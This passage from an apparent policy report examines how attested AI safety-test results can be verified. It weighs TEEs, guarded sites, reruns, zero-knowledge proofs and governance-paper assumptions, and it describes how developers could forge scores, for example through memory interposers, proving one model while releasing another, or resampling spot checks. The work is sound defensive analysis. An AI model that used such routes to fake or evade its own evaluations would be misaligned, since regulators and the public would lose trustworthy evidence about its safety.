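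The developer and evaluator could also guard a site together. They would inspect the server, seal it, generate new keys and agree that neither side may enter alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, to check claims about how a model was trained. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no hardware can rule it out. Ansari considers on-site inspection possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

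| Where the server is | Who could attach a device | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | The developer | False score; stolen questions |
| Commercial cloud | The provider's staff | Collusion; a forged claim about location |
| Evaluator's premises | The evaluator's staff | Stolen weights |
| Jointly guarded site | Neither side alone | Tampering before the seals; attacks over the network |

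### How much a report should change a reader's mind

A simple calculation shows how much these arrangements matter. Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any report, that a model has a 70% chance of truly passing the test. Assume that every passing model gets a genuine report, and that developers of failing models forge one with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with a report truly passes is

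0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*f*)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 such models pass and 300 fail. If *f* is 0.01, three of the failing models also get reports, so 700 of the 703 reports (99.6%) are true. If *f* is 0.3, 90 of the failing models get reports, so 700 of the 790 reports (88.6%) are true.

Forgery does more damage when the reader expects few models to pass. The last column below shows a harder test, with an expected pass rate of only 20%.

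| Chance that a failing developer forges a report | Chance the model truly passes, starting from 70% | Chance the model truly passes, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 71.4% |
| 0.3 | 88.6% | 45.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% |

On the harder test, with *f* at 0.3, a model with a valid report is more likely to have failed than passed. In the bottom row, every failing developer forges a report, so a valid report is no evidence that the model passed.

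These values of *f* are illustrative. Each can be thought of as the share of failing developers who would cheat if they could, multiplied by the chance that they succeed. If 30% would cheat and all of them could do so on their own servers, *f* is 0.3. If moving the test to a guarded building stopped 29 out of every 30 attempts, *f* would fall to 0.01. In this example, most of a report's value therefore comes from testing in the guarded building.

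### A second vendor or a second run

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from different vendors, so that each reader can choose which to trust. A reader could also insist that both results agree, in which case a forger would have to break both TEEs. However, using two TEEs makes it harder to keep the weights and questions secret, because a flaw in either one could expose them.

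The benefit also depends on where the machines are. If the 30% of developers who would cheat had a one-in-ten chance of breaking each TEE, and the two chances were independent, requiring both would reduce *f* from 0.03 to 0.003. But a developer that owns both servers can work on each for as long as it likes. Researchers have forged reports from current Intel and AMD processors, so a second vendor may add little in that case.

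An independent rerun doesn't rely on the original machine. At Schnabl and colleagues' GPU prices, repeating a test of 100,000 tokens costs 12 cents. The difficulty is getting access to both the weights and the questions. An evaluator could pick a few attested results at random and demand reruns on its own servers. A developer that had forged a score for its real weights would then have to hand over weights that match the published hash, and the model would probably fail the test.

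Even without tampering, two runs of the same model on the same input may not match exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so a GPU that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different result, which can change the word a model outputs. Allen and colleagues describe two remedies. One forces every machine to calculate in the same order, and the other accepts differences within a measured tolerance.

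If two parties still disagree, a referee can settle the dispute by checking a single step instead of repeating the whole computation. Each party records a commitment, such as a hash, to the state of its computation after every step. The referee compares the records at the halfway point. If they match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until one step remains, then checks that step. This works as long as at least one party is honest, but anyone who might raise a dispute must be able to run the model.

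### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a model produced certain answers without revealing its weights. The proof depends on mathematics instead of a chip maker's key, so an interposer cannot help anyone forge it.

To produce a cryptographic proof, the developer first publishes a hash-like commitment to the model's weights. The developer then expresses the model's calculations as a large set of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that this is slow because the proof must account for every intermediate value, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

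zkLLM reportedly takes 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens correctly. DeepProve can reportedly prove 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a far smaller model. A company called Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, on one H100.

Secure multi-party computation is a related method in which the developer and auditor run the model jointly without showing each other the weights or questions. Allen and colleagues report that PUMA, a leading system of this type, takes about five minutes per token. At these rates, a test of 100,000 tokens would take roughly as long as shown here, though the hardware and security levels differ:

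| Method | Model size (parameters) | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU, no proof | 8 billion | 8 minutes |
| Nitro enclave | 8 billion | 15 hours |
| Zero-knowledge proof, Attestable | 31 billion | 31 minutes |
| Zero-knowledge proof, zkLLM | 13 billion | 11 hours |
| Zero-knowledge proof, DeepProve | 0.1 billion | 10 hours |
| Multi-party computation, PUMA | 7 billion | 347 days |

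The time that zero-knowledge proofs take is therefore no longer enough to rule them out for a one-off safety test. *NanoZK* (2026) proposes such a test, in which the auditor sends questions and the developer returns each answer with a proof that the auditor checks against the published commitment.

Without a working TEE to keep the questions secret, the developer still sees them in plaintext, so the auditor needs new ones for every test.

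The proof also has to be about the right model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof can show only that some set of hidden weights produces the output, and those may not be the weights the developer advertised. A developer could prove the score of one model and release another. To rule this out, the developer would have to provide a proof for every answer it later gives users, or run the released model in a TEE that checks the hash. The second option would again rely on hardware.

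Proof systems also usually work with whole numbers, so the developer must first convert the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) found that a converted model chose the same next token as the original only about 85% of the time. The converted model's safety score could therefore differ from the original's.

Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. They divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 chunks and proved five of them in 21 minutes. The first and last chunks are always proved, and the verifier picks the other three at random. If exactly one of the remaining 161 chunks is false, the check has a 3 in 161 chance of finding it, or about 1.9%. Reaching 95% would take 160 separate checks. Someone other than the developer must also make the random choice, after the developer has committed to its results. Otherwise the developer can keep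 trying until the sample misses the false chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in a test on GPT-2.

Methods that need less computation offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needs 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes a few milliseconds because the verifier checks only one path through the network. According to Allen and colleagues, statistical checks of this sort can catch a provider that runs a different model, but cannot yet reliably catch one that invents the entire record of the computation.

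### When someone breaks the platform later

A signature remains mathematically valid after researchers break the machine that produced it, but the reader has to reconsider how likely forgery was. Someone who set *f* at 0.01 in early 2025 would have been 99.6% confident in a report from a TDX server. If they raised *f* to 0.3 after reading TEE.fail, their confidence would fall to 88.6%, although they had learned nothing new about the model.

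The date of the report is weak evidence that it is genuine. If a public log shows that the report existed before anyone published the attack, any forger must have found the attack independently, as a second team did with Foreshadow.

Doubt about one report can extend to others. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest chaining reports, so that one shows how a developer fine-tuned a model and the next shows how the resulting model scored. If the first report is false, the later ones may still be accurate, but the model's recorded history is false. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, every answer to a user includes the original score, so the log's operator would need a way to notify the serving TEEs when an auditor withdraws it.

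Revoking the old machine's key does not reveal the true score, so someone has to rerun the test on a machine that people still trust. A rerun is useful even if the questions have leaked since the original test, because people can use the published hash to confirm that the weights are the original ones, which cannot have been trained on the leaked questions. However, the rerun requires those weights, and a developer may have little reason to keep them for a model it no longer sells.

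An auditor can prepare for this by recording the following when it accepts a result:

- the complete CPU and GPU reports, their certificates, the random number it sent and the vendors' reference data on that day
- the processor's and GPU's identifiers, where the server was, and who had physical access or administrator rights
- when someone last inspected and sealed the server, and whether it generated new keys afterwards
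- every run that started, including those that produced no score
- where to find sealed copies of the weights, questions, test code and random settings, and who can release them for a rerun
- the date on which the result first appeared in a public log
- what would lead the auditor to withdraw the result

An attested safety result should also list the physical attacks considered. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of security for AI on local devices, recommends that claims about physical protection state which attacks the designers tested, which they defended against and which they excluded. For a safety score, a reader would learn more from an entry such as "memory interposers: excluded, server on developer's premises" than from the signature.

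### What AI governance papers assume

Papers on AI governance published in 2026 disagree about how far to trust TEEs. *AI Identity* (2026), which reviews standards for AI agents, calls TEEs the most powerful tool for audit records. It says they guarantee the integrity of code and the confidentiality of data, and that a verifier can confirm that an agent runs in an uncompromised environment without physical access to the machine. TEE.fail and DDRop contradict this, since they produced reports that passed verification but were false.

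*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should build controls into hardware instead of restricting access to AI models. It says that TEEs and related technologies already provide several of the necessary functions, or soon will, and that current hardware can protect a model's weights. This is reasonable for a remote intruder if the server's firmware is up to date, but much too optimistic if the attacker is the server's owner.

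Ansari is more cautious about using a TEE to prove to a regulator that a developer ran a particular safety evaluation and got a particular result. The paper on hardware governance says this needs further research and development before governments can rely on it, and cites Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe as warnings. Another of its reasons, that confidential computing does not yet work across several GPUs, is out of date because NVIDIA now supports it on up to eight.

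A later paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), assesses 20 ways of governing AI models after their release, including how each would fare if the company running the model were the adversary. Companies already sell the basic technology for 15 of them, but none is adequate against a company with the resources of a state. The attacks on memory suggest that forging a TEE report takes far fewer resources. A regulator that accepts any validly signed report is therefore trusting every owner of a suitable server. Its rules could instead specify who may hold the machine, which processors are acceptable and when a developer must submit to a rerun.
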